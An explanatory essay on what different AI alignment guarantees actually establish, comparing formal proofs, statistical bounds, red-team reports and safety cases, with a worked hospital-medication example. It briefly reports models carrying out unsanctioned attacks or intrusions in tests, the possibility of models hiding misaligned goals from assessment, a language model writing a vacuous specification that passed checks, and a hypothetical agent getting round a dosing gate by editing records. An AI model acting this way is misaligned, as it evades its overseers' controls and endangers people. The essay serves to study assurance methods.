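# What different alignment proposals mean when they promise a guarantee

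## The parts of a guarantee

In AI alignment, a guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds, with a stated strength, under stated conditions. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email, payments or a company's files. Developers align them mainly through further training, much of it on human feedback. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that such training makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers, companies and governments want stronger assurances, and they use the same few words for very different kinds.

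Two claims from early 2026 show how widely guarantees vary. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura (2026) described how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. The agent then proved that compressing any data with the rewritten library and decompressing it returns the original. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested four Claude models as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios set inside AI companies. It found no case in which a model spontaneously sabotaged the research.

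The theorem covers inputs that nobody has tried, while the AISI result covers only the scenarios that AISI ran, though a hurried reader could take both to mean "this does not go wrong". AISI itself wrote that its findings were not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work.

### Five things to ask for

Such claims are easier to compare when each is written in the same form: the object, the property, the strength, the conditions, and who can check the claim.

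| | The compression theorem | The sabotage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The Lean code that compresses and decompresses | Four Claude models acting as research agents |
| Property | Decompressing compressed data returns the original | No unprompted sabotage of safety research |
| Strength | Every case | None found in 297 scenarios |
| Conditions | Input under 1 GiB; the proof checker, compiler and runtime work correctly | The scenarios resemble real work; models act the same when they recognise a test; the graders catch sabotage |
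| Who can check | Anyone who reruns the proof checker | People with access to the models and transcripts |

The object of a guarantee can be a piece of code, a trained model, the whole system around the model, or an outcome in the world, and it is easy to confuse them. For instance, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that an agent cannot break certain agreed limits, even if the agent is malicious. Their theorems are about a gate that each of the agent's actions must pass through, and they do not examine the model. Results about models do not generalize well either. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that a newer model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than its predecessors. This does not contradict the April result, which concerned a different model and a different behaviour, but it shows how little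 of the field one clean result covers.

The strength of a guarantee varies even within the technical literature. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. It counts three things as a quantitative guarantee: a proof, an upper bound on a probability, and an asymptotic guarantee, meaning one that a method approaches as it gets more computation. Two weaker claims are more common in practice: that testers looked for problems and found none, or that qualified people weighed the evidence and judged the risk acceptable. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes worst-case guarantees as the strongest but hard to obtain for large systems, and probabilistic ones as more feasible but able to miss rare events. It says testing offers no formal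 guarantee, though the participants still thought it crucial.

A condition is anything that must be true for the guarantee to apply and that the guarantee does not itself establish. The clearest account of conditions comes from engineers who work on cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones under software control. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which someone has established for a mathematical model, from an operational guarantee, which is a fact about a real machine in a real place. Their rule for getting from one to the other is

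(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where "⊨" means "satisfies". On the left, the model m and the design data x satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the whole situation u, model and reality together, satisfies the assumptions A. Only then does the real system w in its environment e satisfy the operational guarantee G. If A fails, Ĝ remains a perfectly good theorem about m, and nothing follows about w.

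Li and colleagues extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024. They found that engineers rarely specify such assumptions in a precise and testable form, and that papers seldom state some of them outright, including those about neural networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, which proves properties of programs, as offering "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. The same document adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

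Guarantees also differ in who can check them. The compression proof is public, and a small program can re-examine every step. Outsiders must take some other results on trust, because the model was unreleased or the transcripts are private. Certification falls between these cases. NASA's *Product Verification* describes it as an audit in which an authority receives the body of evidence and decides whether a design may fly.

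This applies outside AI too. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) suggests that software engineers record every property of a program with its value, the credibility of that value, and its source. In Shaw's example, the response time of one program has five entries, including a requirement, a benchmark result with high credibility, and a field observation with low credibility. Someone who said only that the program "responds within 10 milliseconds" would leave unclear which of these they meant.

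### Theorems, estimates, judgements and promises

Guarantees with the same wording can also rest on different kinds of support. A theorem follows from its premises, so anyone who accepts the premises and the proof must accept the theorem. An estimate comes from a sample and has a margin of error. An expert judgement is only as reliable as the expert. A promise of conduct describes what an organisation intends to do, and the organisation can change its plans.

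Real documents mix these. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. One of the report's general claims is that Anthropic's assessment "found no evidence" of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, which is the result of a search. Another is that the model is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of that kind, which is an expert judgement. The first claim sounds more factual, but it is only as strong as the second, because finding no evidence would mean little if the model could hide its goals.

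Promises of conduct appear mostly in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. These promises also have conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for stating its assumptions because its framework acknowledged that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) require many assumptions but did not specify them.

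### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished two senses of "correct". Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Validation checks whether the specification, and the product built to it, is what people wanted. NASA phrases the verification question as "Was the end product realized right?" and the validation question as "Was the right end product realized?" Its software handbook advises engineers to check that they have defined the right behaviours before the main building work begins.

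Shaw retells a case, originally from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which the gap did damage. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers who wrote that instruction meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that let in catalyst, the substance that drives the reaction. The program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. The software had followed the instruction as the programmers understood it, and it would have been easy to prove that it kept all its settings unchanged.

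Verification can't fix a flawed specification, because a proof only shows that the system meets the specification. The flaw isn't always a misunderstanding that careful discussion would resolve. De Moura, a strong supporter of proof, points out that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor encodes values, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

### Probability and confidence

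A statistical claim contains two numbers, the system's failure rate and the level of confidence in that rate. People often omit one of them.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard example. If a safety system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, an assessor may claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would survive 4,602 demands in a row with probability 0.999 to the power 4,602, which is about 1%. For the claim to hold, each kind of demand must be as common in the tests as in real operation, and whoever scores the tests must never miss a failure.

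AISI's 297 scenarios do not meet the first condition, because AISI constructed them by varying the purpose of the research, the method and the threat to the model's own continued operation. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in real work. If the scenarios had been drawn at random from real work, finding no failures would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 at about 95% confidence.

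What should one do with the leftover doubt? Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure rate is below y, and will commit to nothing further. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate is y with probability 1 − x, and with probability x the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

For an expert who is 99% confident of a rate below 1 in 2,000, this comes to 0.010495, or roughly 1 in 95. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To claim 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000. But after just 50 representative demands without a failure, the 1 in 95 improves to about 1 in 1,750.

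Britain faced this problem when it licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The original requirement was that the software in the reactor's main protection system fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted this. Later testing supported the revised figure at high confidence. But Bishop and colleagues point out that at the time it was unclear how confident the assessors were in that figure, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Much the same gap exists in AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, so a decision-maker still has to ask how likely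 the claim is to be true.

### How a guarantee disappoints

Sometimes a condition is false. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent test the Lean version of the compression library zlib on more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run and that the proofs assume is correct. Conditions can also fail in more ordinary ways. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and in July 2026 it disclosed three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and when the company went through those in August, it found a fourth case.

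A condition may also hold when the claim is made and lapse later. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, which supports a low estimate of its failure rate on similar roads. If other drivers then get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the roads are no longer similar to those in the test.

In other cases every condition holds, but the property isn't the one the reader cared about. The compression theorem establishes that data survives compression and decompression, but not that compression makes it smaller. It would be true even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The same library also contains code for opening ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that code, and kirancodes's agent found that a 156-byte file could make it crash the program.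 Slogans can also overstate what was proved. On a slide a month after the announcement, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, summarised the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem is narrower, because it has a size limit of 1 GiB. De Moura had earlier called that limit an artefact of how the AI built the proof, one that a human engineer would probably remove, and few users will run into it.

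A guarantee can also be true and relevant but too loose to be useful. A bound that gives no information is called vacuous, and the clearest example is a failure rate of at most 100%. Whether a tighter bound is useful depends on the application. A limit of 1 failure in 95 might be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that runs a reactor.

### A hospital's medicine orders

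Suppose an AI agent writes a hospital's medicine orders. It reads a patient's record, chooses a drug and a dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. The hospital's one firm requirement is that the agent must never order an overdose.

Even this short sentence needs validation. An overdose might mean a dose above the maximum in a reference table, or one above what this patient can tolerate, given their weight, kidney function and other drugs. Two orders that are safe separately might also be dangerous together. Suppose the hospital settles these questions and goes to five suppliers, each of whom offers a guarantee.

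- With a proof about software, the hospital would know that a checking program between the agent and the pharmacy passes no order above the limit in its table, whatever the agent writes.
- With a statistical bound, it could be 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's orders are overdoses, so long as future patients resemble those in the test sample.
- A theorem about training in the limit would tell it that the agent's rate of overdoses approaches zero as training continues without end.
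- From a red-team report, it would learn that people who spent some weeks trying to trick the agent into ordering an overdose did not succeed.
- With a safety case, it would have a written argument, which reviewers found convincing, that the risk of an overdose is acceptably low on these wards.

All five suppliers could put "assured against overdoses" on their brochures. The first supplier's guarantee would not help if the table had the wrong limit for a child. The second depends on patients resembling one another, which they often don't. *Science of Safe AI* warns that each new patient might be unlike the data on which a system trained. The third applies to an agent with unlimited training, but the hospital is buying one whose training has stopped.

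## Proofs that software meets its specification

The hospital's first supplier is offering formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Engineers have decades of experience with how such guarantees fail.

### How a machine-checked proof works

Suppose a program receives a requested dose d and a limit L, and must return a dose to dispense. The specification might require the returned dose to be at most L for every d and L. The program returns d if d ≤ L, and L otherwise. The proof has two cases. When d ≤ L, the program returns d, which is at most L. When d > L, it returns L, which meets the specification because L ≤ L. These cases cover every possible pair of numbers, so the proof doesn't require testing any of them.

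A checker is a program that reads a proof and confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Real proofs can run to many thousands of lines, and few people would believe them without a checker. The trusted base is everything assumed correct without proof: the checker itself, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the runtime and the hardware.

The specification needs as much care as the proof. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the specification above, so a sensible engineer would also require the program to return any dose within the limit unchanged.

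Most programmers test their code rather than prove it correct. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. The format's official description gives three sample outputs for one step, building a lookup table, and each can be used as a test. The blogger also used Lean to state four properties that hold for every input, including that the table has the right size and that no entry can send the decoder to a position outside it. Proofs like these used to take a lot of work. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and programming it. By July 2026, several language models could prove the four Zstandard properties in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the blogger's code to make it easier to reason about.

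Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because Lean checks every proof with its kernel, a small proof checker. De Moura argues that a kernel should be a few thousand lines long, so that people can audit all of it, and that others should rewrite it independently as a cross-check. Several groups have done so for Lean. But the kernel only checks proofs of statements about a program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who wants those statements to hold for the program that runs must also trust the compiler.

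### What the compression theorem covers

Lean-zip is the Lean version of zlib. Its main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, holds at every compression level. By June 2026 the theorem no longer had the 1 GiB limit. In the version on the Lean project's slides, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it. The AI agent also proved matching theorems for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip.

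The theorem covers only data that the library's own compressor produced. By itself, it does not establish what the decompressor does with a damaged file or one built by an attacker, how long the program takes, or how much memory it uses. It also does not establish that other programs can read the compressed files, because a compressor and decompressor that shared a private format would satisfy it too. The evidence for compatibility is that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.

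### Where verified software has failed

In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes explored these gaps by using an AI agent to hunt for bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first removed lean-zip's theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was correct and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Fuzzers are programs that generate huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes.

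The unproved ZIP archive code crashed because it requested as much memory as the archive's header listed for the compressed data, without comparing that number with the size of the file. A tiny archive whose header listed several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip tool checks the header first.

The more serious bug, in Lean's runtime, was an arithmetic error. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest number that fits in a 64-bit computer's arithmetic is 2^64 − 1. If n is that large, the sum wraps around past zero and comes out as 23. The runtime would then reserve only 23 bytes, and the program could write far more than that.

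The Lean programming language deserves some of the credit for the clean result on the rest of lean-zip, because its design prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not. The fuzzers found no memory errors caused by lean-zip's own code, even in the unverified archive code. Tools that look for memory errors also can't tell whether the decompressed data is right. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Lean as a language than for the theorem. kirancodes mentions a closer comparison from 2011, in which researchers tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

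The most thorough study of this kind, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined three distributed systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems are programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate and are what the developers had proved correct. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

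Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, was written as if a single request to the operating system would return a client's whole message, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another system was designed for a network that never duplicates messages but ran on one that can, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Two more were in specifications. The last three were in the verification tools, and two of those could lead the tools to approve incorrect programs.

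These results support the use of proofs. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed known bugs in mature distributed systems that had no proofs, and many of those bugs were in the protocols. In the verified systems, the bugs were concentrated in interface code, typically a few hundred lines long, and a testing tool that the researchers applied to that code detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the study still gives engineers a practical rule, which is to prove the difficult core correct and thoroughly test the interface code around it.

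A proof checker can also accept an invalid proof because of an error in something it relies on without checking. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean can evaluate an expression by applying its logical definition or, faster, by running compiled code and accepting the result. The two methods gave different results for one operation, which extracts part of a string of text. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole string. A proof that used both methods could therefore conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from such a contradiction.

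The kernel worked correctly, but it started from a false premise. Lean records each use of compiled code in a proof as an extra axiom, which is an assumption accepted without proof. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the "proof" of Fermat's theorem would have seen this extra axiom beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers removed the disagreement within five days of the report.

Lean's reference manual recommends stricter checks for less trustworthy proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that compares the theorem with a statement written by a trusted person, builds the proof in an isolated environment, and can check it with several independent kernels. An earlier Lean page for the tool is a good model of how to state a guarantee, because it lists the conditions, such as a correct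 kernel and a secure sandbox, before describing what is "guaranteed" if they hold. Even when every kernel accepts the proof, Lean cannot establish that the proven statement is the one its author had in mind.

### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour comes from the numbers that training produces, and nobody has a precise specification for "recognises a stop sign". Researchers usually prove something more modest, called local robustness. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines it, if x₀ is a sample that belongs to class c, then the network f must give the same answer for every input x within a small distance ε:

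‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = c.

For a picture, ε might be 1/255, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel value. The certificate then means that changing any or all of the pixel values by at most one brightness step each cannot alter the answer. It covers only that picture and its near copies, so a different picture needs its own certificate.

Verifiers commonly analyze a whole range of inputs at once, computing bounds layer by layer on how far each value in the network can move. If the score for the right class stays above the others even in the worst case, the property holds. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the analysis on each.

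An annual competition gives a fair idea of what these tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winner settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it was included to challenge the tools, which doesn't mean that any tool verified it. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team that supplied them had cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these small networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

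The problems with broader properties used smaller networks. One group required a safety condition to hold in every state of a control task, and its networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The language problems used two sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated variations of each sentence, used another model to turn each variation into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A verifier then had to prove that the classifier gave the same answer for every point in the box. The proof did not cover the model that turned sentences into numbers, and a rewording that the researchers had not generated could fall outside the box.

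The verifiers are part of the trusted base, and some make mistakes. In the main track, the organisers counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from one tool, whose positive verdicts are unsound according to its own description. The count rose to 495 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. They considered this tolerance because computers round numbers differently, so the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. A proof about a network on paper may therefore not quite apply to the network on a particular chip. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that a small independent checker could examine, as Lean does, though this is a long-term goal of the organisers.

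By late 2026 researchers could certify parts of a language model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token (a word or part of one) contributes to the processing of the current one. For a single head, Ataei's method computes an upper limit on the output in a chosen direction when the inputs vary within a small region. These limits are typically four to twenty times tighter than those from the standard methods. Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the current token can vary along with the others, even with only two tokens, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes easy when the current token is fixed.

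Formal methods still fall well short of verifying whole language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main methods apply only to small networks so far, though it predicts that they will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. It also reports that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of how changes to a text affect its meaning. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas changing a pixel's brightness by one step barely alters an image. Faster verifiers would help with larger models, but they would not supply that description.

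### Proving the software around the model

The alternative is to prove something about the software through which the model acts, without examining the model itself. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes this approach, and the gate of Ciliberto and colleagues is based on a similar idea. A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to read that text, recognise a request and carry it out before anything happens to a file or a bank account.

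Moon and Varshney give this program a fixed list of action types it accepts. The proof represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any action of those types. The verifier must show that the program produces only effects that a written policy permits, whichever action the model returns. The proof does not depend on the model's training, abilities or goals, so a more capable model cannot invalidate it.

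The argument has two premises. The first is that in a simplified version of the program, every possible sequence of actions leads only to permitted effects. The second is that the detailed version always follows the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and each step of the detailed version has a matching step in the simplified one, with the same action. If the simplified step is safe, so is the detailed one. By induction, every effect of the detailed version is permitted, for any sequence of actions. This result applies to a deployed agent only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through this program.

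Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that it reads files only inside one folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. The verifier took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover an agent that reaches the network by some other route, or a bug in the operating system, so it recommends isolating the agent as well. The proof also doesn't cover timing, hardware faults or several processes running at once. PocketFlow's list has only four types of action, and larger frameworks would need more proof work. If one of the accepted actions is "run any command", the guarantee rules out very little. The policy can refer to actions and their details but not to the meaning of what the model writes, so it doesn't cover honesty or manipulation.

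The work's subtitle describes its guarantees as "independent of alignment", which is accurate only for the effects that the policy covers. An agent with permission to send email could still persuade an employee to do something the program would block, and every message would comply with the policy.

The experience with distributed systems applies directly to Moon and Varshney's proof, which follows the pattern of IronFleet, one of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined. Both the proof and IronFleet use a verifier called Dafny. The Lean project, which has a rival product, describes Dafny's trusted base as "vast". A small piece of unverified code also passes the model's actions to the proved program, and most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in connecting code of this sort.

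A proof can be valid even when the specification restricts nothing that matters, although De Moura writes that a proof, unlike a set of tests, "cannot be gamed". This happened in one trial by Moon and Varshney, who had language models write the specifications and proofs. The template for the safety policy had no field for what one agent did, and a language model that could see the agent's code left the nearest field empty. The safety condition concerned the entries in that field, so with no entries it was true in every case. The specification passed three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

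### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some people argue that nobody can prove an AI system safe, even in principle. The best-known argument relies on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns an automatic test for some property of programs, and it has four premises:

- The property is about what a program does, not how its text looks.
- Some programs have the property and some lack it.
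- The programs may use unlimited time and memory.
- The test must give the right answer, yes or no, for every program.

Rice proved that no such test exists. Suppose a test could determine whether any given program ever orders an overdose. For any program P that orders nothing, we could build a new program that runs P and then orders an overdose. The new program orders an overdose if and only if P finishes, so the test would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

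A single call to a language model does not meet the third premise. The model has a fixed size and accepts a limited amount of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and one could in principle try them all. The obstacle is computing time, as with Ataei's hardness result, because trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. An agent that writes programs and runs them without a time limit comes closer to meeting the conditions of Rice's theorem. Even then, the theorem rules out only a test that works for every program, so it may still be possible to prove a particular program safe.

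Hasan (2026) gives a newer argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros.

1. Write each interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy.
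2. Assume that compliant interactions are plentiful: for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) strings of length m comply with the policy.
3. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so some compliant interactions are highly complex.
4. Take any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large n, it proves some statement of the form "x complies, and K(x) > n".
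5. A short program could then go through the proofs until it reached such a statement, and print x. It would need to contain only the proof system and the number n, so its length would be a constant plus roughly log n.
6. For large n this is shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n. So beyond some point the system proves no such statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity n, but this doesn't follow. The argument shows that a verifier cannot prove both that an interaction x complies and that its complexity exceeds n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second is unprovable on its own for large n, and a verifier doesn't need to prove it. Suppose the policy is that a dose must not exceed 10 milligrams, and x includes a patient record with a million random digits. The verifier can certify every compliant interaction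 by comparing the dose with 10, however complex the record is.

For some policies, no fixed proof system can prove every true case. For example, no such system can prove "This program will never order an overdose, however long it runs" for every program of which it is true. This limit follows from the older work of Gödel and Turing, not from the complexity of the interaction.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is a good idea, but it would not get around the limit if the limit were real, because an attached proof still has to satisfy some fixed checker, and no proof can be attached where none exists. The idea works because the system can refuse to act on any output without a proof.

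The same reply applies to Rice's theorem, because engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can design programs to be provable and reject any they cannot prove, although this means rejecting some safe programs. The reply is strong for conventional software. Lean-zip is one example, and Amazon runs a component with a machine-checked privacy proof in a commercial service. The language models that changed the Zstandard code to make it provable used the same strategy on a small scale.

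The reply is weaker so far for neural networks. Researchers have trained networks to be easy to verify and simplified transformers for the same purpose, but the results are small, and the simplified transformers were much less accurate than ordinary networks, which classify well over 90% of the same pictures correctly. The reply doesn't yet apply to honesty, because nobody has written a specification of honesty that a system could be designed to meet.

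### The hospital's gate

The reply works for programs like the hospital's gate, which looks up the drug and the patient, calculates a limit and rejects any order above it. The proof's value to the hospital depends on the accuracy of the table of limits and the patient's record, and on there being no other way to obtain the drug.

An error in the patient's record can do as much damage as a wrong limit in the table. Suppose a drug's limit is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and a child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms. A nurse enters 44 in the field for kilograms. The gate then calculates a limit of 660 milligrams instead of 300 and passes an order for more than twice the safe dose, as its specification requires. If the agent has permission to edit records, it can cause the same failure itself by raising the recorded weight before it places the order.

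Other routes around the gate are easy to overlook. The agent might message a nurse to ask for the drug, or use an older ordering system that the hospital keeps for emergencies. It might also place two orders an hour apart, each below the limit. Both would pass through the gate because of a gap in the specification, which limits single orders but not their total.

Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. The hospital can stop the agent from editing weights, have a second person check them, add a 24-hour total to the specification, and block the agent's access to the old system. It should also test the code that connects the gate to the records and the pharmacy, since a proof about the gate assumes that this code passes on a dose of 5 mg unchanged.

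## Proofs about effects in the world

The hospital's gate checks each order separately, but a drug can build up in the body over several days. Suppose a child takes 300 mg of a drug once a day, which is within the limit in the gate's table, and more than 600 mg in the body at once is dangerous. If the child's kidneys clear half of the drug each day, the amount just after each dose is 300 mg, then 450, then 525, and it never exceeds 600. If the kidneys are failing and clear only a fifth each day, the amounts after the first three doses are 300, 540 and 732 mg. The gate approves all three orders because each one is within the limit.

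Ruling this out requires a proof about the patient as well as the software. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named a family of proposals for such proofs "guaranteed safe AI". A gate can check an AI system's output, but checking the effects of that output requires some description of how the world works.

### World model, specification and verifier

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria:

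- The specification states how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a proof, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

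An appendix states this mathematically. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions. A world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. It returns a set because people cannot put a number on every uncertainty. A hospital may know that nurses give 2% of doses late, but have no basis for estimating how likely a child with a rare disease is to respond in a particular way. The model includes the possible responses, and the verifier must check all of them. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

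For the child's drug, let a_k be the amount in the body just after dose k, d the daily dose, and r the fraction of the drug that remains after a day. The world model is

a_(k+1) = r·a_k + d.

Because r varies between children, the model allows any value from 0.2 to 0.5. The specification is that the amount never exceeds 600 mg, and the gate keeps d at or below 300 mg. If a_k ≤ 600, then a_(k+1) ≤ 0.5 × 600 + 300 = 600. So if the amount starts at or below 600 mg, it never rises above that, however long the treatment lasts and whatever the agent orders.

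This proof applies only if the child's r is at most 0.5, the child starts with no more than 600 mg in the body, and 600 mg is a safe amount. It needs no information about how the agent works. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a world model may be much easier to understand than an AI. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### How the proposal grades its parts

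Each component of the framework can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked.

World models run from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can see inside. At level 2 a machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3 human experts have fully audited the models. The drug model would belong here if pharmacologists had checked it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The proof about the hospital's gate comes close to level 5, because the gate blocks an order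 above the limit whatever the patients are like. But a level 5 specification can't guarantee much about patients, because in some possible world any dose is fatal.

Specifications range from level 0, which means having none, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 1 human judges rely on their intuitions, and at level 2 an opaque AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 covers limited properties that someone can write by hand in a formal language, such as the 600 mg limit. Level 4 puts logic on top of neural networks that have learned what concepts such as "person" refer to. At level 5 an AI writes the specification in parts that people audit, and at level 6 people write a comprehensive specification themselves.

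The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the testing stops. At level 9, the true probability of failure is no higher than the number the verifier gives, and a formal proof is the case where that number is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

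The paper counts only levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. This makes sense, because every real test stops at some point, and below level 8 nobody can calculate what it has missed. But the paper's definition of "guaranteed safe" also includes systems with asymptotic guarantees, which belong at levels 6 and 7. The hospital could receive a proof that no child exceeds 600 mg, a bound of 1 child in 1,000, or a risk estimate that would become accurate with unlimited computing, and "guaranteed safe" would cover all three. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly uses the heading "guaranteed safety by design" for both systems that are certain to meet a specification and systems that meet it with some guaranteed probability.

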